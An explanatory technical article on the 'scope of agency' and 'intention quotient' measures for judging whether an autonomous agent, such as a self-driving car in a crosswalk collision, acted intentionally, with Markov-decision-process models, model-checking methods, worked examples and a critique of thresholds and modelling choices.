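# Measuring intentional behaviour and scope of agency in autonomous agents

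## The question the measures answer and the terms they use

Measuring an autonomous agent's intentional behaviour means estimating from its decisions whether it acted as though it were trying to bring about a particular event. The agent can be a robot, a driving program or any other software that chooses its own actions, and the event is usually a harm for which someone must be held responsible. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023), published at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), proposed two measures, the scope of agency and the intention quotient. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, revised their definitions and extended them to arbitrary sets of situations.

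The running example in both works is a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk. A parked truck had blocked the car's view, and the road was slippery. The investigator has the car's software and a record of positions and speeds up to the collision. The car may have driven so as to hit the pedestrian. It may have driven with no regard for where the pedestrian was, which points to negligence in its design. Or it may have driven with care, and the truck and the slippery road caused the collision. The record of a single collision can look much the same in each case.

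Ideally, engineers would prove software correct before releasing it, but such proofs are often infeasible for autonomous agents, so the examination comes after the harm. Courts already treat a human defendant's premeditated act differently from a mistake. Cano Córdoba and colleagues argue that a manufacturer whose agent harms intentionally should likewise meet a higher standard than one whose agent harms through negligence or bad luck. They present this only as plausible, since nobody had yet worked out a liability scheme for autonomous agents. They do not address who is responsible, who pays, or whether a machine could have consciousness or free will.

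### Reading intentions from a program

An investigator would quickly find the intentions of an older family of agents, belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs, because they keep separate stores for what the agent takes to be true, what it wants in the long run and what it is doing about it now. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) defines the intentions as the goals that the agent is actively pursuing. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) describes the simple cycle by which the program picks them. The programmer writes a library of rules, each naming a goal, a plan to achieve it and a condition under which the plan is reasonable. For example, a driving agent might have a rule that changing lanes is a reasonable way to leave the motorway when it believes that the exit is near. The agent looks for a rule that fits its current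 goals and beliefs, then moves the plan into an "intention base", which holds the partly executed plans it has committed to.

The intention base is an actual data structure. Rao (1996), who formalised the agent language AgentSpeak(L), explained that builders of BDI systems used data structures because the logics of belief and intention were too complex to run directly. Current designs still use them. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) specifies an interpreter in which the set of intentions starts empty and a plan's steps begin to run when an instance of that plan becomes an intention. An investigator could therefore stop a BDI car just before the collision and read from its intention base what it was trying to do. The entries would still need some interpreting, since a goal called "clear the crossing" could cover waiting or ramming.

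A trained agent has no explicit list of intentions. In reinforcement learning, the usual way of producing such an agent, it tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each and adjusts its choices towards a higher long-run total. Training produces a rule that turns situations into actions, often a neural network with many numerical weights, none of them labelled "intention". The reward function, if the developer shares it, records what the training encouraged, but the agent may have learned it badly. With enough access to the rule itself, an investigator can find out what the agent would do in any situation, including situations that never arose, and examine what those choices favour.

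That approach needs a simpler idea of intention than law or philosophy would use. Cano Córdoba restricts the word to the state of the world towards which an agent plans, and formally to a set of such states. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions are more than a product of beliefs and desires. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, summarise his view of intentions as partial plans of action that an agent has committed itself to carry out. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, formalised this commitment in logic by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. In the strictest version, the agent keeps the goal until it believes that it has achieved it or that it never can. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, set out to connect this theory to working systems. Cano Córdoba and colleagues take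 from them the notion of an intention as a set of states that the agent has committed to reach.

The measures keep only the goal from these accounts of intention, dropping Bratman's plans and the beliefs on which Cohen and Levesque's conditions depend. The goal may be enough to work with because an agent with limited resources has to plan towards a goal to reach it, so the goal should influence its choices. Whether this influence counts as intention is open to dispute, and Cano Córdoba claims only that an agent "shows evidence" of intending something. He also notes that Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown, in their well-known textbook on multiagent systems, call the attempt to define intention formally "the road to hell".

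### The model and its terms

The mathematics is easier to follow with a simpler example than the car. Suppose a commuter must get to work by nine. She can walk, which makes her late three times in ten, or go to the bus stop. Eight times in ten the bus comes promptly and gets her to work on time. Otherwise the bus is overdue, and she can keep waiting (late half the time) or take a taxi (late one time in ten).

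This is a **Markov decision process** (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The states here are "at home", "at the stop, bus overdue", "at work on time" and "at work late". A state has to contain everything relevant to the decision, because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. For the car, the state includes the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian, and the condition of the road.

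A **policy**, written π, assigns an action to each state. "Go for the bus, and take a taxi if it is overdue" is a policy. Both works assume the policy is deterministic and has no memory, so the same state always produces the same action. A policy also covers states the agent never visits, so the policy of a commuter who always walks still specifies what she would do at the bus stop.

A **trace** is a sequence of states, and it is valid if at every step some action has a nonzero probability of leading to the next state. In the commute, "home, stop, late" is a valid trace, but "home, late, on time" is not, because no action undoes being late.

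The **target event**, S_I, is the set of states that the investigator suspects the agent of acting towards. For the commuter it contains only the state "at work late", and for the car it contains every state that counts as a collision.

The **reachability probability** P_π is the chance that an agent following policy π from a given state ever enters the target event. A commuter who goes to the bus stop and waits if the bus is overdue has a 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 chance of being late when starting from home. The chance is 0.50 when starting from the stop with the bus already overdue.

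**P_max and P_min** are the highest and lowest reachability probabilities that any comparison policy achieves from that state. The commuter has only four policies, so it is possible to write them all down:

| Policy | Chance of being late, from home | Chance of being late, from the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Bus, then taxi if overdue | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Bus, then wait if overdue | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Walk (would take a taxi at the stop) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
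| Walk (would wait at the stop) | 0.30 | 0.50 |

From home, P_min is 0.02 and P_max is 0.30; from the stop, they are 0.10 and 0.50. The investigator may leave some policies out of the comparison. For example, Cano Córdoba and colleagues exclude policies that stop the car when no other road user is near, because any normal driver would look dangerous compared with a car that never moves.

Such a table would be too large to write out for a realistic model, so probabilistic model checking computes the probabilities instead. The user supplies the full list of states, actions and transition probabilities, together with a property, here "the system eventually enters S_I". Under a fixed policy, each state's probability of reaching the event is the average of its successors' probabilities, weighted by how likely each successor is. That gives one equation per state, and the algorithm solves them together.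 For P_max it chooses the action that gives the largest value in each state, and for P_min the smallest. From the stop, the commuter's maximum is the larger of 0.50 and 0.10; from home, it is the larger of 0.30 for walking and 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10 for the bus. The results are exact for the model, unlike estimates from a few thousand simulated drives, but mistakes in the model can make them wrong. Computation time grows polynomially with the model's size. For the traffic case, with about 120,000 states and 400,000 transitions, Cano Córdoba reports that a call generally took less than a second. Statistical model checking can handle models too large for this method by estimating the probabilities from sampled runs, but it is less precise.

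### Intention with perfect information, and why agents fall short of it

Suppose the agent knows the MDP perfectly and acts on that knowledge without error. It then intends the target event if it maximises the probability of reaching it, that is, if P_π equals P_max from every state. Cano Córdoba and colleagues note that a similar definition follows from earlier work by Gerardo Simari and Simon Parsons, who mapped BDI agents onto optimal policies in MDPs.

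The 2023 paper makes maximising an event's probability a necessary condition for intending the event. An agent that doesn't maximise it therefore doesn't intend the event, but an agent that does may still not intend it. In the thesis, Cano Córdoba writes "if and only if", which makes maximising sufficient as well. This is hard to accept as it stands. The car's policy has no effect on whether lightning strikes the road, so every policy gives the same probability. Every policy therefore achieves the maximum, and every car would intend the lightning. The 2023 version avoids this result and is the safer of the two.

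Both works also apply the test to single states, where passing counts as evidence of intention. The commuter who goes for the bus and then waits shows evidence of intending to be late when she is at the stop, because waiting there is her worst option for arriving on time, but she shows none at home. Only the commuter who walks, and who would wait if she were ever at the stop, passes in every state.

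This test is far too strict for real agents. A car that causes a collision with probability 0.299 when 0.300 was possible would fail it, and under the 2023 wording would even show evidence of *non*-intentional behaviour. Cano Córdoba gives three reasons why an agent that aims at an event may still miss the optimum.

- **Imperfect training.** The developer trains the agent to reach the event but stops before the policy has settled on the best one.
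- **Competing goals.** The agent pursues several things at once and gives up some of its chance at one for the sake of another. The car in the thesis's own case study is like this: its author programmed it to get to the end of the street and to hit the pedestrian if the opportunity arose.
- **A wrong model of the environment.** The agent learned in a world slightly different from the one in which the investigator judges it. Its training may have had the wrong probabilities, or conditions may have shifted since. The mismatch can also come from the investigator's side, when an agent trained in a continuous world has to fit into a model with a finite grid of positions and speeds.

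From these he concludes that an agent with an intention will still stay close to the optimum, so closeness is the thing to measure. He asserts this step without proving it, and it depends on the shortfall being small. Suppose a commuter does want to be late but believes that the bus is overdue seven mornings in ten, when the true figure is two in ten. She thinks that going for the bus and waiting gives her a 0.35 chance of being late, a higher chance than walking would give. The actual chance is 0.10, which is much nearer to the minimum than to the maximum. Her error is large, and Cano Córdoba has slight ones in mind. But an investigator cannot tell from the policy alone how large the agent's error was, and a strong competing goal, such as avoiding a walk in the rain, would lead her to the same choice.

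The two measures replace the yes-or-no test with degrees. The intention quotient places the agent's probability of reaching the event on a scale where 0 is the lowest probability that any comparison policy achieves and 1 is the highest. The scope of agency is the difference between those two probabilities. The larger it is, the more an investigator can rely on the quotient. For the lightning, the scope is zero, so the quotient has no meaning.

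## Building the model, the event and the comparison policies

Before running a model checker, an investigator has to decide what goes into a state, how finely to divide space and speed, which states count as the event, which policies to compare the agent with, and where the trace starts and stops. The driving model that Cano Córdoba and colleagues built for the crosswalk collision is small enough to go through choice by choice.

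### The state and the grid

A state in the driving model has three parts. The first contains the car's position, in whole metres along a 60 m stretch of road, and its speed, as a whole number from 0 to 5 m/s (18 km/h). The second contains only the pedestrian's position, on a 60 m by 15 m grid. The third contains circumstances that stay fixed throughout a scenario, such as how slippery the road is and whether the parked truck is there.

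At each step the car brakes, accelerates or coasts. On a dry road, accelerating adds 1 or 2 m/s at random, braking subtracts 1 or 2, and coasting either maintains the speed or reduces it by 1. On the slippery stretch, braking and accelerating may also have no effect. The pedestrian stays put or moves one metre, with probabilities that favour using the crosswalk and keeping out of the car's way. A "hesitancy factor" adjusts this behaviour. Despite the name, it ranges from 0 for a pedestrian who never steps into danger to 1 for one who ignores the car.

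If the state left out speed, the model would give a car moving at 1 m/s and a car moving at 5 m/s the same chance of stopping in time. The list of actions matters as much. None of the three actions turns the wheel, so no comparison policy can swerve, and failing to steer around the pedestrian won't count against the car, even if it could have done so.

The truck is harder to model than the slippery road. A policy on an MDP chooses its action from the whole state, including the position of a pedestrian behind a truck. Unless something in the model prevents it, the safest comparison policy can brake for somebody the real car couldn't have seen, which makes a careful driver look careless by comparison. The obvious fix is to allow only policies that choose the same action in any two states that are indistinguishable from the car. But the usual algorithm picks the best action in each state separately,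 so it can't enforce this rule. Cano Córdoba lists the pedestrian's "visibility status" among the state variables and reports that scenarios with a high scope of agency generally have no truck in the way. The truck therefore seems to affect the calculation, but neither text explains how.

Rounding positions to whole metres and speeds to whole metres per second gives a coarse grid. Cano Córdoba expects the grid to preserve the agent's overall behaviour, though not every fine detail. Those details could matter here, because a driver that slows by 0.4 m/s on noticing a pedestrian might look, after rounding, exactly like one that doesn't react. But a finer grid takes more computation. Halving the spacing of the car's two coordinates, its speed and the pedestrian's two coordinates multiplies the number of states by about 32. A reasonable compromise is to start with the coarse grid, refine it once,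 and check whether the probabilities change.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues ran the model on TEMPEST, a probabilistic model checker that one of them, Bettina Könighofer, had helped to develop. The model's 120,000 or so states are hard to reconcile with the printed description, whose ranges for position and speed give about 3.9 million combinations. On their conference poster, they describe a smaller state, made up of the car's speed and the pedestrian's position relative to the car, but that gives only about 19,000 combinations. It also omits the car's position on the road, which is needed to determine whether the car has reached the slippery stretch. Model checkers often build only the states that the system can reach from its starting point, which may explain the figure of 120,000. Rebuilding the model would require the code as well as the paper.

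### The event

The investigator has to write the target event in a form that software can check in any state. For the collision, the 2023 paper and the thesis both give this condition:

|x_p − x_c| ≤ 5 **or** |y_p − y_c| ≤ 5

Here x is the distance in metres along the road and y the distance across it, with p for the pedestrian and c for the car. Read literally, the condition counts any state as a collision if the two are within 5 m of each other in *either* direction. This includes a pedestrian 50 m down the road who is roughly in line with the car, and one well off to the side as the car drives past. About 70% of the possible placements of a car and a pedestrian on the published grid would be collisions. Replacing "or" with "and" lowers the share to about 11%.

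That one word could make the measures useless. A car that drives to the end of the street has to pass the pedestrian, which brings the two within 5 m along the road. If the car waits instead, the pedestrian crosses in front of it and comes within 5 m across the road. Almost every policy would reach the event almost every time, so P_max and P_min would both be close to 1 and the scope of agency would vanish, as it did for the lightning.

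The published experiments found clear gaps between the two extremes, so they probably used "and", which would make the "or" a misprint. The "or" appears in Cano Córdoba and colleagues' paper in the conference proceedings and again in Cano Córdoba's thesis two years later. Only the code, for which the 2023 paper refers readers to an online repository, could confirm which condition the model checker received.

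Even with "and", the collision condition is broad enough to include a pedestrian 5 m ahead and 5 m to the side, about 7 m away. Some slack along the road makes sense. Neither text gives the length of a time step, but if it is one second, a car at full speed moves 5 m per step and could skip past a pedestrian between steps if only exact contact counted. The same slack isn't justified across the road, because the pedestrian moves at most 1 m per step. The condition also ignores speed, so a car that stops 4 m short of the crosswalk and waits while the pedestrian walks by counts as having collided with them. An investigator who wants to know whether the car was trying to hurt someone would do better with a narrower box and a requirement that the car be moving.

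### The comparison policies

In the case study, the comparison set Π leaves out any policy that stops the car when no pedestrian is within 15 m. The paper doesn't explain this distance, but it is consistent with the model's braking. If each step lasts one second and the brakes slow the car by only 1 m/s per step, a car at full speed on a dry road travels at most 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 m before it stops.

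The rule is still ambiguous. If it forbids only a complete stop, a car that drives the whole street at 1 m/s remains in the comparison, and P_min will be very low. If it also forbids braking, a car that reaches the slippery stretch at 5 m/s may be unable to stop in time, and P_min will be higher. The stated aim was to exclude "unreasonably slow-moving cars", which surely include a car that drives the whole street at 1 m/s.

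Removing cautious policies from Π can raise P_min but never lower it. If P_min rises, the agent is closer to the bottom of the scale, so its intention quotient falls even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Removing reckless policies can lower P_max, which raises the quotient. A manufacturer defending its car would therefore want Π to contain few cautious policies, while the injured pedestrian's lawyer would want it to contain many.

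Some exclusions are also easier to compute than others. If a rule forbids an action in certain states, the investigator deletes that action from those states and runs the same algorithm as before. A rule about the whole journey, such as a minimum average speed, is harder to compute because the state would have to include the time and distance so far.

Cano Córdoba adds that the agent's own policy must belong to Π, a condition the 2023 paper left unstated. Without this condition, an agent more cautious than every policy in Π would get a quotient below 0, and one more dangerous than all of them would get a quotient above 1. So if the suspect car does stop on empty roads, the investigator has to widen Π to include its policy.

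### The trace

The reference trace leads up to the harm, but the sources are inconsistent about its last state. Cano Córdoba and colleagues define the trace as ending inside the target event, but their example describes it as the states "prior to the collision". After the collision, every policy has reached the event with probability 1, so the scope is zero and the quotient is zero divided by zero. Including that state adds no information about the agent and lowers the average scope over the trace. In a six-state trace, the length shown on the poster, the average is a sixth lower than it would be without that state. Ending the trace one state before the event avoids the problem.

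There is no published rule for where a trace should begin. Nothing the car does in the last metre before impact can change the outcome, but if the trace begins a minute earlier, most of its states have little to do with the pedestrian. One sensible starting point is the moment the pedestrian comes within the distance already used for the comparison policies. The thesis also offers an alternative to traces, a "ball" that contains every state within some distance of the event, which lets an investigator study how a car behaves near walls, for example, without modelling the rest of the city.

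Cano Córdoba recommends that everyone involved agree beforehand on how much evidence will be enough. They should also agree beforehand on where the trace starts and ends, since a party who has already seen the scores could move the start until the average suits them.

The case study uses a hand-written trace and driver, but a real accident record might not fit the grid. For example, if the car's log shows its speed dropping from 4 m/s to 1 m/s in a single step, the trace is invalid, because the model's brakes can reduce its speed by at most 2 m/s per step. The investigator would then have to correct the model before continuing.

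### Whether anyone has a correct model

All of this assumes that somebody can write down the right probabilities. Cano Córdoba and colleagues concede that in many cases no correct model of the environment is available, but they see grounds for optimism in realistic driving simulators and digital twins (virtual copies of a particular machine, updated with data from it). The 2025 thesis repeats this argument almost word for word.

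It works better for the car than for the pedestrian, because engineers can test a car's brakes on a wet track as often as they like. Another chapter of the thesis, on automated valet parking, validates its car model. Turning a simulator into a model that a model checker can use takes extra work, because a simulator produces sample runs and the model checker needs the full table of probabilities. Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues have already done this in *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM*, where they derived probabilistic models of a drone's search-and-retrieve missions from engineering simulations and used a model checker to generate the best controllers.

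An investigator could also skip the table and use statistical model checking, which needs only sampled runs. Junges et al. (2018) argue that safety-critical systems need stronger guarantees than the confidence intervals from simulation. After an accident, an estimate might be good enough, at least for P_π. P_max and P_min are harder to estimate this way because they are the highest and lowest values across a huge number of policies, and an investigator can learn from sampled runs only about the policies that produced them.

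Nobody has a digital twin of the pedestrian. In a doctoral thesis, Wang (2026) trained simulated pedestrians to trade time pressure against walking effort as people do. Wang also tested a behaviourally realistic pedestrian, alongside the rule-based one in the CARLA simulator, against a full automated-driving control system. Cano Córdoba and colleagues cite CARLA in their reply. If its pedestrians still need this kind of work, realistic roads and vehicles don't guarantee realistic people. An error in modelling the pedestrian's readiness to step out affects P_π, P_max and P_min at once, and there is no reason to expect the resulting errors to cancel.

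So the reply doesn't remove the objection, though an investigator can reduce the problem by trying several defensible models. For example, the case study sets the pedestrian's hesitancy factor at 0.5. If the conclusion changed at 0.4 or 0.6, it would be weak.

### A model to solve by hand

A much smaller version of the crosswalk example has only four states. In Far, the car is approaching and the pedestrian is some way ahead. In Near, the pedestrian is right in front of the car. Safe and Crash are the two end states, and the target event contains only Crash. The probabilities are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

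| State | Action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Far | Brake | Safe (0.8) or Near (0.2) |
| Far | Coast | Near (1) |
| Near | Brake | Crash (0.3) or Safe (0.7) |
| Near | Accelerate | Crash (0.9) or Safe (0.1) |

With two actions in each of two states, there are four policies:

| Policy | In Far | In Near |
|---|---|---|
| A | Coast | Accelerate |
| B | Coast | Brake |
| C | Brake | Accelerate |
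| D | Brake | Brake |

The reference trace is Far, then Near. It leaves out the crash that follows. Any of the four policies could have produced this trace, including D, because braking in Far still leads to Near one time in five. The investigator therefore can't identify the driver from the sequence of states alone and needs the policy as well.

The model leaves out speed. In reality, a car that braked in Far would be moving more slowly when it reached Near than one that coasted, so it would have a better chance of stopping. Fixing this would require splitting Near into slow and fast versions, each with its own probabilities.

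The small model also shows how much the result can depend on the choice of comparison policies. If the investigator forbids braking in Far, in the spirit of the 15 m rule, C and D are excluded. B is then the most careful driver left and can't be faulted for coasting towards a pedestrian, although it could have done better if C and D were included. Whether braking in Far is timid or merely careful depends on what drivers owe to pedestrians, which model checking cannot determine. This example keeps all four policies, so D, which brakes at every opportunity, sets the standard of care.

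## Calculating scope of agency and intention quotient

The hand model has four drivers, A to D, and one trace, Far then Near. To score a driver in a state, an investigator needs P_π, P_max and P_min for that state.

### Solving the model backwards

Write T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In a state that belongs to the target event, all three probabilities are 1. In every other state they satisfy the following equations, where Σ adds up over all possible next states s′ and a stands for any action that the comparison policies may take:

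- P_π(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) × P_π(s′)
- P_max(s) = the largest value, over all actions a, of Σ T(s, a, s′) × P_max(s′)
- P_min(s) = the smallest value, over all actions a, of Σ T(s, a, s′) × P_min(s′)

Each state's value depends on the values of the states after it, so the calculation starts with the final states. Crash has the value 1, and Safe has the value 0 because no path leads from Safe to Crash.

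In Near, braking gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, and accelerating gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. So P_max is 0.9, P_min is 0.3, and the scope of agency is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.60.

Starting in Far, a driver who wants a crash will accelerate on reaching Near, where the crash probability is then 0.9. Coasting in Far always leads to Near, so it gives a crash probability of 0.9, while braking gives only 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. P_max is therefore 0.9. A driver who wants to avoid a crash will brake in Near, where the crash probability is then 0.3. Coasting in Far gives 0.3 and braking gives 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so P_min is 0.06. The scope of agency in Far is 0.9 − 0.06 = 0.84.

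The same backward pass, with each driver's own actions, gives P_π. The intention quotient ρ = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min) follows:

| Driver (action in Far, action in Near) | P_π at Far | P_π at Near | ρ at Far | ρ at Near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (coast, accelerate) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| B (coast, brake) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.286 | 0 |
| C (brake, accelerate) | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.143 | 1 |
| D (brake, brake) | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

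For B at Far, for example, the quotient is (0.30 − 0.06) / 0.84 = 0.286. C's quotient at Far is lower than B's, even though C accelerates towards a pedestrian standing in front of the car. This is because C brakes in Far and so reaches Near only one time in five.

The same scale applies to a driver who chooses at random. Suppose a fifth driver tosses a coin in Far to decide between coasting and braking, and always brakes in Near. Its chance of a crash from Far is 0.18, halfway between B's and D's, so its quotient there is 0.143. P_max and P_min don't change, because the average of two actions' crash probabilities can't fall outside their range. Cano Córdoba notes that a policy with finite memory is also manageable. The model checker takes the same time as before to compute P_max and P_min, but the time for P_π is multiplied by the number of memory states.

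### Models with loops

Unlike the hand model, a traffic model can return to earlier states. If a stopped car and the pedestrian both stay put, the state leads back to itself. If that can go on forever, the equation for the state reduces to P(s) = P(s), which any number satisfies. The correct collision probability is 0, since a car that waits forever never hits anybody. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) describes how model checkers combine numerical methods with an analysis of the model's graph that can find the states where a probability is exactly 0 or 1.

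For the remaining states, the most common numerical method is value iteration. It starts with 1 in the target event and 0 everywhere else, then applies the equations repeatedly. In the hand model, P_max reaches its final values after two rounds, one for Near and one for Far. In a model with loops, the values rise gradually towards the answer, so the program needs a stopping rule. Stopping when the values barely change can give an answer that is too low. For example, suppose a state leads at each step to Crash with probability 0.01, to Safe with probability 0.01 and otherwise back to itself. The true probability of a crash is 0.50, but a program that stops once a round adds less than 0.001 will report about 0.45.

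According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular model checkers had this defect until about a decade earlier. Their standard value iteration gave only lower bounds and had no sound rule for stopping. Linear programming gives exact answers but often performs worse on models with more than a few thousand states, and the traffic model has about 120,000. *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) cites newer forms of value iteration that compute both upper and lower bounds.

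An investigator should ask for both bounds, because the quotient magnifies small errors when the scope is small. Suppose P_min is 0.500, P_π is 0.505 and P_max is 0.510, which gives a quotient of 0.5. If each probability could be off by 0.001, the true quotient could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The same errors would barely change the quotient at Far, where the scope is 0.84.

### Scoring a whole trace

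An investigator usually wants one score for the events leading up to the harm. For a trace τ with n states, Cano Córdoba and colleagues define the scope of agency as the plain average over the states:

σ(τ) = (1/n) × Σ σ(s)

The intention quotient of the trace is a weighted average, in which each state's weight is its scope:

ρ(τ) = Σ σ(s) ρ(s) / Σ σ(s)

A state where the driver could do little then counts for little. The formula becomes simpler after one substitution. Since ρ(s) is (P_π − P_min) / σ(s), multiplying it by σ(s) leaves just P_π − P_min. The scope itself is P_max − P_min. So

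**ρ(τ) = Σ (P_π − P_min) / Σ (P_max − P_min)**

In words, add up how far the driver was above the minimum in each state, and divide by how far the worst possible driver would have been above it. For the trace Far, Near, the denominator is 0.84 + 0.60 = 1.44 and the average scope is 1.44 / 2 = 0.72. The quotients are:

| Driver | Sum of P_π − P_min | ρ for the trace |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 + 0.60 = 1.44 | 1 |
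| B | 0.24 + 0 = 0.24 | 0.167 |
| C | 0.12 + 0.60 = 0.72 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |

An unweighted average of the two quotients would give B 0.143 and C 0.571. The weighting raises B's score because B's one mistake, coasting, happens in Far, where the scope is larger, and lowers C's because C's worst conduct happens in Near, where the scope is smaller.

The sums also double count some choices, because P_π at Far already includes whatever the driver would do later in Near. C's acceleration therefore adds 0.12 at Far and another 0.60 at Near, while B's coasting adds 0.24 at Far and nothing afterwards. A bad choice late in the trace can count in every earlier state as well as its own. C's quotient is three times B's, although C is less likely to crash from Far. This conflict matters when judging which driver is safer.

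Late good behaviour works the same way. Cano Córdoba illustrates the trace measures with an imaginary agent that stays close to P_max until the last state, where it moves towards P_min. He considers this change too little and too late to exonerate the agent. His judgement fits the formula, because the earlier probabilities already account for the agent's braking at the end. If they are still close to P_max, either the braking hardly helps or the agent seldom reaches the state where it brakes. B's braking in Near, by contrast, prevents most crashes and lowers B's quotient at Far from 1 to 0.286.

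### Thresholds and verdicts

On their poster, Cano Córdoba and colleagues base a finding of intention on whether the agent came close to maximising the chance of the event and whether it could have behaved otherwise. The intention quotient measures the degree to which the agent meets the first condition, and the scope of agency does the same for the second. To reach a verdict from these measures, the investigator sets a lower and an upper threshold for the quotient (0.25 and 0.75 in the case study) and a minimum for the scope (0.5 in the case study).

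- **Intentional:** the trace has a scope of at least 0.5 and a quotient of at least 0.75.
- **Non-intentional:** the trace has a scope of at least 0.5 and a quotient of at most 0.25.
- **Not enough evidence:** the scope is below 0.5, or the quotient lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

All four drivers in the hand model have a scope of agency of 0.72, which is high enough. A gets the verdict "intentional", B and D get "non-intentional", and C, with an intention quotient of 0.5, gets "not enough evidence". In the published case study, the car has an intention quotient of 0.73 along the reference trace and a scope of 0.18. Both are too low, so the investigator has to examine counterfactual scenarios before reaching a verdict.

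"Not enough evidence" covers two different situations. The published trace has too little scope for even a quotient of 1 to prove much. C's trace has plenty of scope, and the model specifies exactly what C does in every state. But the trace shows no clear tendency either way, and measuring the same two states more precisely wouldn't change that.

The 2023 paper also applies the quotient thresholds to single states, without requiring a minimum scope of agency. Under that rule, a driver who raised the chance of a crash from 0.500 to 0.501, when 0.501 was the maximum, would show evidence of intentional behaviour. The thesis omits this rule, which is sensible.

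Cano Córdoba calls the three published values "reasonable arbitrary choices" and expects each application to set its own. The minimum scope of 0.5 is demanding because it requires the best and worst comparison policies to differ by 50 percentage points on average. Suppose the most dangerous policy on a given road leads to a crash one time in ten and the safest one time in a thousand. A driver who matches the most dangerous policy is a hundred times as likely to crash as one who matches the safest, but the scope is only 0.099, so the verdict can never be "intentional". For rare harms, an investigator would need a much lower minimum, or a trace that covers only the moments when the danger was high.

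### Comparing the thresholds with standards of proof

Cano Córdoba suggests that the thresholds could follow the standard of proof in the proceedings. Criminal convictions typically require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, while many systems decide civil cases on the preponderance of the evidence. Schweizer (2013) explains in *The civil standard of proof* that common law sets the criminal standard much higher than the civil one. An investigator might then raise the upper threshold from 0.75 to, say, 0.95 for a criminal case.

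The comparison supports stricter thresholds when more is at stake, but it doesn't determine what the thresholds should be. The law article *Burden of Proof* describes the US civil standard as requiring the plaintiff to show that the defendant is more likely than not to be liable. That standard concerns the probability that a claim is true, whereas the intention quotient measures where an agent's driving falls between two extremes. C's quotient of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean there is an even chance that C wanted to hit the pedestrian, and moving the threshold to just above 0.5 wouldn't reproduce the civil standard. To relate the quotient to that probability, a court would need to know how often agents that aim at a harm get scores this high, and how often other agents do.

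The three verdicts also don't match the possible results of a trial. The plaintiff has to prove intent, so "not enough evidence" and "non-intentional" would both defeat the allegation, but an engineer deciding whether to repair the car would treat them very differently.

### How modelling choices change the verdicts

The choices an investigator makes before the calculation can change these results without any change in how the car drives.

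Adding Crash to the trace, with its scope of 0, lowers the average scope from 1.44 / 2 = 0.72 to 1.44 / 3 = 0.48, just below the minimum. All four drivers, including A, now get "not enough evidence". Their quotients stay the same because Crash adds 0 to both sums. The published trace would stay inconclusive either way. If its last state is the collision, leaving that state out raises the average scope only from 0.18 over six states to about 0.22 over five.

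Suppose the record begins five steps before Far, and in each of those steps the car moves on to the next state whatever it does. For every driver, the chance of a crash from each of these five states is then the same as from Far. Their scope is also 0.84, even though the car's actions there make no difference, because scope measures what the whole policy can still change from that state onwards. With the five extra states, the denominator is 6 × 0.84 + 0.60 = 5.64. B's quotient rises to 6 × 0.24 / 5.64 = 0.255, and C's falls to (6 × 0.12 + 0.60) / 5.64 = 0.234. B and C have exchanged verdicts even though neither drives differently, so C is now "non-intentional" and there is not enough evidence about B.

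This problem is more serious than the extra Crash state because no simple rule determines where a trace should start, and the choice can determine the outcome of the case.

**Excluding cautious drivers.** Ruling out braking in Far leaves only A and B. The lowest chance of a crash from Far then rises from 0.06 to 0.30, which is B's own chance. B's quotient falls from 0.286 to 0 at Far and from 0.167 to 0 for the trace. The verdict on B remains "non-intentional".

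**Excluding reckless drivers.** An investigator might also rule out accelerating in Near because no reasonable driver would do it. That leaves B and D, so P_max is now 0.30 in both states, and B achieves it in both. In Near, the scope is 0 because both drivers brake. B's quotient for the trace is 0.24 / 0.24 = 1, the highest possible. The average scope is only 0.24 / 2 = 0.12, so the verdict is "not enough evidence", but only the minimum scope prevents a finding that B meant to crash. The comparison set therefore needs to keep some drivers who would do harm on purpose, however unreasonable they are, so that the top of the scale still represents an agent that aims at the event.

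A state where P_max equals P_min has no scope, so its quotient is undefined. Strictly, the weighted average is then undefined for any trace containing such a state, because one of its terms is 0 times an undefined number. The ratio of sums avoids this problem because the state adds 0 to both the numerator and the denominator. A trace then has no quotient only if none of its states has scope. Software should therefore compute the two sums directly instead of calculating a quotient for each state.

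### Reaching and avoiding

An investigator could instead ask whether the car was trying to *avoid* a collision. Cano Córdoba proves that this gives no new information. The chance of avoiding an event is 1 minus the chance of reaching it, so the highest chance any policy has of avoiding it is 1 − P_min and the lowest is 1 − P_max.

The scope for avoidance is the difference between them:

σ′ = (1 − P_min) − (1 − P_max) = P_max − P_min = σ

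The quotient for avoidance puts the agent's own chance, 1 − P_π, on the new scale:

ρ′ = ((1 − P_π) − (1 − P_max)) / σ = (P_max − P_π) / σ = 1 − ρ

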